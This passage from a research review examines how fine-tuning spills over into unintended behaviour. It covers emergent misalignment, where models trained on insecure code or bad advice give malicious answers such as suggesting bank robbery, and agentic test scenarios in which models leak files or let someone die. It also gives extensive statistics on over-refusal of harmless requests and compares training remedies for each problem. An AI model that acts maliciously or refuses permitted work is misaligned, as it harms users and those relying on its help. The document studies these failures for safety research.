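Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior arose because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the test scenarios gave the model tools and a goal to pursue on its own. Good behavior had come to depend partly on the chat setting, and perhaps on the assistant's name, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude.

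To weaken this link, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat prompts used in RL. The user requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. Even so, behavior on the test scenarios improved somewhat faster during training. This was RL, not SFT, but the change to the prompts broke a correlation between safe behavior and the absence of tools.

To show that a behavior applies broadly, the training prompts have to vary in the feature that might wrongly limit it. Other kinds of variety may not help. A thousand more word problems, however diverse, would still all be math, so the data would fit both boxing only math answers and boxing every answer. When the data fit both a narrow and a broad reading, the model does not always learn the narrow one.

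### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Training on data other than insecure code can also produce broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers. In every area, training on incorrect answers led to broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

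In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), an open 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. This was positive-only SFT, since every training example showed bad advice and none showed good advice on another topic. The behavior did not spread quite evenly. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training material, and less common on questions about the model's worldview or everyday relationships.

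Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the behavior inside and outside the training topic. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on about 5,400 examples from one of four areas. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 52% of held-out coding questions but only 4% of general questions. The model trained on bad legal advice gave them to 23% of held-out legal questions and 25% of general questions. The same training method thus produced mostly narrow misalignment from one dataset and broad misalignment from another. The legal model also gave many incoherent answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned, so its rates are less exact than they look.

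The loss of earlier safety training can't be the main reason that fine-tuning on bad advice makes a model broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that bad advice caused a similar degree of misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Lost safety training may still contribute. Kaczér and colleagues found that even secure code raised misalignment on general questions from 0.1% to 1.3%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

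### The broad solution can be cheaper

Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. As Kaczér and colleagues summarize it, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the model's weights than misalignment on one topic, and is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, but the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty.

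In the three-weight illustration, positive-only training moved each weight by 2.31, for a total distance of 4.0 (the square root of the sum of the squares). A model that responded to harmful intent alone would have to move one weight by 6.94 to reach the same training loss. The broad solution, which uses every feature the training examples share, is therefore the smaller change, and some of those features are also present in prompts where the behavior is unwanted.

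By this reasoning alone, boxing should have spread too. It may not have because features differ in strength. Suppose boxing depends only on a bias, which applies to every prompt, and on a feature that marks math questions. If that feature has a value of 1, training the model to box 95% of math answers also raises boxing elsewhere from 1.8% to 37%. If its value is 3, gradient descent changes that feature's weight three times as much as the bias, and boxing elsewhere reaches only 3.5%. The solution that requires the smallest weight change therefore depends on what the model already represents strongly. Qwen models have probably seen many boxed math answers and few boxed gift ideas, which would favor the narrow solution, but this is a guess about their training data.

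Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues provide better evidence that existing features help bad advice spread. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They fitted it to GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona", corresponds to a malicious character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

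The feature therefore existed before anyone trained the model on bad advice. Turning it up is one way to produce bad car advice, but doing so also affects answers about money. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used RL to reward a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, it also became broadly misaligned, even though a score contains far less information than thousands of written answers. They take this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

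Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how aligned its answers would be afterward. The starting model therefore influences the outcome but doesn't fully determine it, since training the same model on different bad datasets did not produce misalignment on the same questions.

They also tested whether a different training procedure could easily find a narrow solution, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns. No run learned the advice equally well while staying clearly better aligned elsewhere. The test covered only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that developers can't rely on adjusting the optimizer to keep a behavior narrow.

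### Making the broad solution more expensive

Developers can instead change what the broad solution costs. Kaczér and colleagues compared two ways to do this, adding a KL penalty to the loss and mixing a small amount of harmless data into the training set. These are the shares of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice:

| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
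| Bad medical advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With 5% random harmless data | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% selected harmless data | 1.5% | 52.4% |

*Results from Kaczér and colleagues, one training run each.*

The KL penalty reduced the spread, but it also weakened the behavior the training was meant to teach. With the other three datasets, misaligned answers within the training topic fell by half or more. This happened because the researchers measured the penalty on the bad-advice examples themselves, so it discouraged any departure from the original model on the same prompts where the training called for one. On an artificial arithmetic task in which the symbols had swapped meanings, the penalized model learned almost nothing, although it did fine on questions in Faroese. Measuring the penalty on questions from other topics would discourage the spread instead.

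The harmless data left the medical behavior intact and removed most of its spread, because a generally malicious model assigns a low probability to harmless answers and so has a high loss on them. The selected data worked better for the same reason. Kaczér and colleagues discarded refusals and chose examples whose answers were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under a normal one, so a generally malicious model would have the highest loss on them.

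Larger amounts of ordinary data may also help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on half harmful advice and half ordinary chat, and only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. The table is more direct evidence, since it compares the same model with and without the added data.

Mixing in generic data doesn't narrow every behavior. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a large Qwen model on about 10,000 answers written from a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct in scenarios where the model could let someone die or leak confidential files. The original model misbehaved in more than 40% of these scenarios and the trained one in about 2%. Mixing in nearly 3,000 of the model's own answers to generic requests raised the rate only to 4%. Added examples narrow a behavior only if a model with the broad version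 of it would answer those requests differently. A generally malicious model would, but a model that is reluctant to leak files can still answer ordinary requests in the ordinary way.

The timing of the generic answers also matters. When de la Fuente and Conmy added them only after the philosophy training, in a separate run, misconduct returned to 41%. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used the same effect to remove misalignment that GPT-4o had acquired from training on insecure code. Training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it.

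This kind of harmless data has the same limitation as the generic instructions in the refusal experiments. The general questions that Kaczér and colleagues used for testing are far from medicine, so they are comparable to the math problems rather than to near misses. A model could pass this test and still give bad advice about nutrition or veterinary care. Another option is *inoculation prompting*, which adds a system prompt with instructions to produce the bad behavior during training and removes it afterward.

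### Habits tied to the wrong feature

Each dataset discussed so far taught one behavior. Real post-training combines dozens of datasets, and a collection that looks balanced as a whole can still have only positive examples for one kind of prompt. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd habits to this cause in Tülu 3, whose developers published all of its training data.

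One of the datasets has about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back on users. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to make these corrections, but it also wrongly replied that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. In the training data, the form of the question predicted a correction just as well as the false premise did.

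Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model on different mixtures. The model rejected true facts less often when they removed some of the false-invention questions, and also when they added questions about real inventions with straightforward answers. With every mixture, the model still corrected more than 90% of false claims, as intended. The added questions, which form prompt pairs with the original ones, reduced the spillover without any change to the SFT loss function.

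Other accidental cues were harder to foresee. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The model sometimes responds to formal language with unrequested code. In one math dataset, many problems use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and most solutions call a Python tool that Tülu 3 doesn't have. Adding LaTeX to other math problems without changing their meaning made the model use the tool's code 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the tool's results.

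A behavior like this can be both too broad and too narrow. The rebuttals extended to true facts, but these false rebuttals became less common when Murray and colleagues put earlier exchanges before the question, even if those exchanges were themselves rebuttals. The behavior seems to have been tied to the format of the training examples, which was a short question with nothing before it.

Murray and colleagues followed three habits through Tülu 3's checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL, and found that the habits generally persisted. The model gave unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian, omitted the usual introduction before Python code, and used a particular style of math solution when a question had an elaborate framing. Some habits grew stronger at a later stage and others weakened, in no pattern the researchers could predict. The invented tool results persisted even after RL on math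 problems, which rewarded correct answers.

These checkpoints show that a developer who finds a wrong cue in the SFT data shouldn't assume that a later stage will correct it. Nobody designed the later data to remove such habits, so the checkpoints aren't evidence that DPO or RL is bad at removing them. The larger Tülu 3 models, which use the same SFT data, had similar habits.

Models whose training data is unpublished show the same kind of behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no all 20 times it was asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues could not trace the cause without the training data.

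### When the behavior is ignoring the user's text

Spillover can also make a model stop doing something. Many instruction-tuning examples include relevant text in the prompt but ask questions the model could answer from memory. SFT on these examples rewards the right answer even if the model ignores the text, and answering from memory can then spread to prompts where the model needs the text.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that a model's reliance on the text in its prompt rose at first and then fell as instruction tuning continued. In a workshop version of the paper, they attribute the decline to examples in which the text and the model's existing knowledge predict the same answer, much as harmful intent and an alarming word both predicted refusal in the illustration. Only examples in which the text and that knowledge disagree can teach the model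 which one to follow.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, tested a simpler skill, finding one sentence hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. Most of the open models they tested got worse at this after instruction tuning. The skill largely returned when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that show which text came from the user and which from the assistant, so it had not vanished. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model recalled 92% of the key words with the template and 96% without it. Because the markers appear in every instruction-tuning example, the model had learned to attend less to the user's text mainly when they were present, which is conditionalization on a pattern that is always there in normal use.

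Wang, Bai and colleagues looked for examples that depend on the user's text by measuring how much attention a model paid to that text while producing each answer. By this measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets depended on it. They added a special marker to those instructions and trained on the full dataset as usual. At test time, users add the same marker when they want the model to rely on their text.

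The benefit varied widely. Average recall in the hidden-sentence test rose from 34% to 70% for a Llama 2 model trained on one dataset, but fell by about a point for a model trained on another. Scores on a standard reading test rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, usually by one to three points. General answer quality improved in some runs and declined in others, and in the run with the largest recall gain it fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Wang, Bai and colleagues warn that the model may also learn to associate the marker with unrelated features of the examples that carry it, especially when there are few such examples.

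The marker explicitly cues the model to rely on the text, but someone else has to decide when to add it. In the tests, the researchers added it to every prompt. A model trained this way has learned to rely on the text when told to, but not to recognize for itself when the text is needed.

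## Why do safety-trained models refuse harmless requests, and what narrows the refusals?

*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. It is the easiest kind of spillover to measure because public benchmarks contain thousands of harmless requests of this kind.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest, the set of paired prompts from Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, each resembling a harmful request in a different way. Some use words with two meanings or figures of speech like "killing time", while others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or a fictional character's private details. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and partly refused another 22%, often by objecting to the literal meaning before answering the intended one. It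 refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, even though it usually recognized the context that made them harmless.

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated it in *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly moderated model write harmful requests in ten categories and turn each into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. This produced about 80,000 prompts, along with 600 harmful ones to identify models that answer everything. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

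A perfect score on the hard subset may not be desirable. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, are harmful. Choosing prompts that models refuse would tend to concentrate these harmful prompts in the hard subset. Some other prompts are ambiguous, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered.

Llama 2's largest version refused 96% of this subset of hard prompts, and Claude 3 Opus refused 91%. Llama 3.1 70B, released a year after Llama 2, refused only 3%. But a lower refusal rate did not always mean better judgment. Between its first and last versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing 57% of the hard prompts to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of harmful prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of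 0.89, so most of the difference between models was in how readily they refused prompts of any kind.

XSTest no longer distinguishes the leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. They refused 6% to 33% of OR-Bench's hard subset and 15% to 45% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Some refusals come from a separate safety classifier rather than the model. Claude Opus 5 declined 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts itself, and a classifier blocked another 17.4%. Changing the model's training objective would not fix the refusals that come from the classifier.

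Over-refusal is still common in some specialized settings. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three leading models refused more than half of a set of legitimate biology research prompts. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. If its refusals followed risk, it would have refused the borderline prompts more often. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents act or hold back. Models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

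### What a harmful example teaches besides harm

Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to *refusal triggers*, their term for the harmless parts of a harmful request. In the filing-cabinet request, these include the office, the documents and the phrase "explain the steps". Training pairs these details with refusals, along with the harmful ones.

That would explain why the model refused all of the cleaned-up training requests after SFT on refusals alone. Xue and colleagues repeated the training with generic harmless instructions mixed in and gave the refusals only a fifth of the weight in the loss. The model still refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests.

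The generic data helped more as the wording moved further from the training requests. On the loosest paraphrases, which drop most of the original details, it reduced refusals from 96% to 45%. This is what we would expect if generic instructions teach the model that prompts unlike the harmful ones are safe, but barely change how it responds to the prompts most like them.

The researchers found much the same in Llama 2 with a variant of SFT in which each training answer begins with a few words of agreement and then refuses. Refusals of the cleaned-up requests rose from 22% to 95%, or to 67% with generic data. On ordinary chat prompts, the model's internal activity was more similar to its activity on the refusal triggers when it refused than when it answered. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results from the cleaned-up requests.

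### Matched prompts against generic ones

If the triggers cause over-refusal, the harmless training data should contain them. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced the generic instructions, about 22,000 of them, with 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful training requests, each with a helpful answer. They made this change under both SFT and RL, starting from the same Llama 3 model with its safety training removed:

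| | Before training | SFT, generic | SFT, matched | RL, generic | RL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | | | |
| Everyday chat (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17% | 99.9% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
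| **Harmful prompts not refused** | | | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 86% | 1% | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| HEx-PHI | 85% | 0% | 2% | 0.3% | 10% |

*Results from Xue and colleagues, rounded.*

Under SFT, the 248 matched prompts reduced refusals on every harmless set, including math problems, which they don't resemble. Near misses had a similar effect in the worked refusal example. But the model still refused 59% of the hard OR-Bench subset, compared with 17% before training. None of Xue and colleagues' SFT results brings refusals below the starting level, although they write that their method does.

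With generic data, SFT and RL differ enormously on math and database queries but hardly at all on OR-Bench. It is more informative to compare runs that refuse harmful prompts about equally often, as SFT with matched data and RL with generic data nearly do. RL with generic data refused fewer everyday chat prompts (7% against 21%) but many more of the hard OR-Bench prompts (98% against 59%). So the objective made the larger difference on prompts very unlike the harmful ones, while the data made the larger difference on the harmless prompts that are hardest to tell from harmful ones. These results come from one model and one set of harmful requests, so the effect sizes may not carry over to others.

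With matched training data, the RL model refused 18% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, while the SFT model refused 56%. But the RL model also failed to refuse about three times as many SORRY-Bench requests, so some of the difference may be because it is less likely to refuse in general. The RL reward checks whether a response is harmful, so it would not penalize refusing a harmless question. A reward that also penalized needless refusals might give a different result.

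The matched data also reduced refusals of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench by 7 points under SFT and 17 under RL. A developer who cares mainly about stopping harmful answers might not accept the larger drop.

Over-refusal also depends on how closely the harmless training prompts resemble the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless data from looser paraphrases, refusals on everyday chat rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% with the loosest. The closer matches made the model slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. It failed to refuse 8% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with about 4% with looser paraphrases.

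All of these figures come from searching replies for stock refusal phrases. A reply that apologizes and then helps counts as a refusal, and a useless reply to a harmful request counts as a successful attack if it lacks those phrases. The paper's summary score is even less reliable. It is supposed to be the mean of the average refusal rate and the average attack rate, but the published values do not match that formula, so the individual benchmarks are a better guide.

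Absolute refusal rates also vary greatly between papers, so comparisons within one paper are safer. Cui and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 87% of the hard OR-Bench subset, while Xue and colleagues report 5% for the chat version of that model before applying their own training. The scoring method probably doesn't explain the gap on its own, because Cui and colleagues found that phrase matching and GPT-4's judgments usually differ by only a few points.

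### Separating the prompts before teaching refusal

Training on matched data relies on the different answers to separate the prompts, without first changing how the model represents them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the representations first. It starts from the overlap between the gradients for two prompts, which determines how much a training step on one changes the model's answers to the other. In the worked example, a harmful request and a similar harmless one share two of three features, so each step toward refusing the harmful request moves the refusal logit of the harmless one two-thirds as far.

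Lu and colleagues measured the overlap between harmful prompts and near misses (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) in a small Qwen model during ordinary refusal training, using 25 prompts of each kind. The overlap stayed high throughout training, so SFT on refusals was not teaching the model to separate them.

Their remedy is a short contrastive stage before refusal training. It compares prompts with each other, unlike DPO, which compares better and worse answers. The model is trained so that its internal activity halfway through the network is similar for two harmful prompts, similar for two near misses, and different for a harmful prompt and a near miss. The loss gives the most weight to the prompts that the model confuses most. This stage used 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, with the later layers frozen. The model learns which prompts to refuse only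 in the next stage, which is ordinary SFT on 20,000 generic instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals.

The most useful control adds the same XSTest prompts to the SFT data with helpful answers, instead of using them in a contrastive stage:

| | Refusal SFT alone | Near misses added to SFT | Contrastive stage, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% (72%) | 69% (77%) | 83% (81%) |
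| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% (95%) | 53% (95%) | 71% (94%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% (93%) | 59% (91%) | 85% (91%) |

*Share of OR-Bench prompts answered and, in parentheses, share of harmful prompts handled safely, from Lu and colleagues.*

The contrastive stage let all three models answer far more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while their safety scores stayed about the same or improved. Results on XSTest were even higher, but its prompts were in the training data.

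The control may understate what ordinary SFT can do with near misses. The 250 prompts made up about 1% of its training data and were not written to resemble these harmful requests. In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, a similar number of near misses made up all of the harmless data, and each was derived from a harmful training request. The table therefore shows that 250 unmatched prompts help more in a contrastive stage than in a large SFT mixture. Near misses that matched the harmful requests more closely or were weighted more heavily might narrow the gap.

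The method also had side effects. Llama 3's score fell from 56% to 51% on a hard science test and from 45% to 39% on another. A judge model preferred its general answers to those of the model that had only refusal SFT in 46% of comparisons. The larger Qwen model improved on the science test but lost a similar amount in the judge's comparison. Lu and colleagues expect some decline because the contrastive loss does nothing to preserve what the model knows.

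Generic data can evidently work better in SFT than it did in Xue and colleagues' runs in the earlier table. Lu and colleagues' plain refusal SFT used a similar number of generic instructions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and that model refused 41% of OR-Bench prompts, compared with nearly all of them in the earlier runs. The starting models differed, and Xue and colleagues weighted the refusals separately in the loss, which may have increased their effect on training.

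### Explaining the harm without the apology

The refusals in safety data usually begin with a stock sentence, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, followed by reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 generic instructions and 256 harmful requests, keeping the requests the same and editing only the responses. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

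| Responses to harmful requests in training | XSTest safe prompts answered | AdvBench harmful prompts answered | MaliciousInstruct harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, not naming the request | 66% | 3% | 2% |
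| Reasons only, naming the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

*Results from Kim and Kim.*

Removing one sentence from the training responses, leaving only the reasons, nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with the sentence declined, saying that it might cause harm, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Both models were trained with the same loss on the same requests, and neither had seen harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

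The likely explanation is that a stock refusal suits every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it from anything those requests have in common, including an alarming word. Reasons, however, have to change with the request. An explanation that counterfeiting money is illegal doesn't fit a question about blowing up balloons. The two bottom rows of the table support this explanation, because the model was more willing to answer safe prompts after training on reasons that named the requested action than on reasons that could apply to anything.

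An opening sentence can lead the model to refuse safe prompts even if the sentence doesn't express refusal. When Kim and Kim opened every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the safe prompts. The model seems to associate a fixed opening, whatever it means, with the kind of response that followed it in training. In the boxing experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, an irrelevant opening sentence likewise led the model to box answers far beyond math. Using 15 differently worded refusal sentences instead of one raised the share of safe prompts answered to 55%, which was still lower than with no refusal sentence.

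A further experiment shows that a model can learn to associate the refusal sentence with particular words. Kim and Kim gave only reasons in the responses to most harmful requests, but began the responses to the roughly 51 requests containing a chosen word with the refusal sentence as well. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, such as questions about photography, compared with 88% when no response had the sentence. How often it answered harmless prompts about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. The other four words gave the same pattern, although the model answered fewer harmless prompts about money whichever word the researchers chose. The runs differed only in which responses began with the sentence, so this is unusually direct evidence that the form of a refusal can lead a model to refuse in response to the wrong cue.

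Training on reasons alone can make models answer a few more harmful requests. On one test, Llama answered 6%, up from 2%, and a Mistral model answered 6%, up from none. On four sets of harder requests, many disguised to get past safety training, each model's average rate differed by at most one percentage point between training with and without the stock refusal sentence. All the models were small, and Kim and Kim used only a few hundred harmful examples in their main runs. A commercial model goes through much more training, some of which may reintroduce stock refusals.

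### Rewarding the answer that fits

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an RL run at OpenAI in which the reward failed to discourage needless refusals. Annotators rated several answers to each of about 6,000 safety-related prompts, nearly half of which the model was supposed to answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the language model with RL. The resulting model refused every safe prompt in their test.

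The problem was in the comparisons between answers, not the prompts. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their low-rated answers, so across the safety data, refusals were rated good three times as often as bad. Although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, it was enough to teach the model to give refusals of safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. The team fixed this by replacing one low-rated answer to every safe prompt with a refusal. With the same RL algorithm, the next model refused about 15% of safe prompts instead of all of them.

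Their alternative, *rule-based rewards*, does not need the annotators' comparisons. The developers write down what a good response looks like for each type of request. When the model should refuse, a brief apology is good and a judgmental tone is bad. When it should answer, any refusal is bad. Another language model estimates whether each of about 20 simple statements, such as "contains an apology" or "refuses", is true of a response. The reward is a weighted sum of these estimates, added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The developers choose the weights so that the total ranks a set of artificial example responses correctly.

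In a human evaluation with 283 safe prompts and 70 that called for refusal, the results were:

| RL reward | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Helpfulness and corrected human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 3.0% | 2.7% |

*Results from Mu and colleagues.*

The rules eliminated most of the over-refusal but let through a few unsafe responses that the human ratings had prevented. Both safety runs used the same RL algorithm and prompts, but they differed in their SFT examples as well as in the reward, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in the table. A separate test on a smaller version of the system better isolates the reward's effect. In that test, adding the rules to the overcautious reward model reduced refusals of safe prompts by about 16 percentage points.

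How well rules work still depends on the grader's ability to apply them and on the mix of training prompts. Mu and colleagues found that smaller graders led to more over-refusal. The ratio of harmful to safe prompts in RL also mattered, because changing it reduced either over-refusal or compliance with harmful requests but increased the other.

This approach requires someone to decide in advance whether each prompt calls for a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI dropped that requirement for GPT-5. Its motivating example is a pair of prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge, one worded technically and the other more directly. OpenAI's earlier o3 model answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. It had learned to respond to the user's apparent intent, which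 depended on the wording, even though the danger came from the information requested.

*Safe-completion* training scores the response instead. One grader rates its safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. The helpfulness grader also gives credit to a refusal that includes a reason and useful alternatives.

Some invented scores show how this can teach a model when to refuse. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a refusal with alternatives has 0.3. If the request is harmless, both are safe and the full answer scores higher, 0.9 to 0.3. If a full answer would be seriously dangerous, its safety is 0 and the refusal scores higher, 0.3 to 0. In between, a full answer might have a safety of 0.4 and so score 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4), while a perfectly safe general answer without operational detail might score 0.6. The formula favors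 a different response in each case, and nobody has to label the prompts as ones to refuse or answer. But a safety grader that reacts to alarming words would bring the over-refusal back.

Intent still matters under the formula. OpenAI's policy is that the model should refuse when a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. Across about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, the safe-completion model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, human reviewers found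 the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's.

This is good evidence that the method as a whole works, but weaker evidence about over-refusal. The two versions differed in their SFT answers as well as their rewards, and the researchers report helpfulness scores instead of refusal rates. A bare refusal scores 1 on the scale of 1 to 4, so a model can gain points on malicious prompts just by adding advice to its refusals. The largest gain, more than a full point, was on malicious prompts. On harmless prompts, where over-refusal would show up, the gain was statistically significant but small.

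On 620 biology prompts, including some that only looked dangerous, the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness, with no loss of safety. This result has the same ambiguity, because the gain could come from fewer needless refusals or from more informative refusals of the dangerous requests.

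## Does comparing good and bad answers tie a behavior to its cue?

SFT raises the probability of everything in an example answer, including its length, tone and opening words. DPO can be more selective because it compares a better answer with a worse one. If the two differ in only one feature, the two halves of the DPO gradient largely cancel wherever the answers agree, so training acts mainly on that feature.

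### What close pairs can isolate

To test this idea in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, to revise each answer lightly. One revision corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and kept most of the rest. Each pair used the revision as the better answer and the original as the worse one. In a second dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answers from scratch, so they differed from the worse ones in many other ways too.

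The researchers trained the model on each dataset using SFT on the better answers, DPO, or a DPO variant called APO-zero. DPO only widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, while APO-zero explicitly raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's. Before this training, the model scored about 41% on a general benchmark.

| Better answers | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
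| Light revisions | −0.9 | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Written from scratch | +0.5 | −6.9 | −2.7 |

*Change in benchmark score in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.*

When the better answers were written from scratch, SFT on them helped slightly, but DPO did considerable damage, so the harm must have come from the comparison with the worse answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss exploits any difference between the better and worse answers, and many differences in this dataset had nothing to do with quality. Light revisions leave fewer such differences. Still, only APO-zero, of the three methods in the table, gained from them on this test. DPO gained 2.8 points from them on a second version of the test.

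*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answers matters most, and that contrast helps mainly by leading developers to use better ones. That can't easily explain this table, since the stronger model produced the preferred answers in both rows.

Isolating a cue takes pairs of nearly identical prompts, because pairs of nearly identical responses isolate a feature of the answer instead. In the mDPO experiments on questions about images, Wang and colleagues also measured how much such prompt pairs contributed to the rise from 2.28 to 2.96. Adding only the comparisons between images gave 2.50, and adding only the term that keeps the better answer likely gave 2.36, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

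The combined method helped most on questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On these questions, the model has to look at the image to know that it should correct the user. The mismatched image also had to closely resemble the original. On a separate test, 27.0% of responses described absent objects when the mismatched image was a cropped version of the original, compared with 40.7% when it was a random image. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes later work that has also adopted pairs that keep the answer and change the image.

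### A broad comparison on misleading data

If comparing answers helps a model find the right feature, DPO should resist misleading patterns in the training data better than SFT does. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on data with such patterns in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. KTO is related to DPO but learns from single answers labeled good or bad instead of from pairs.

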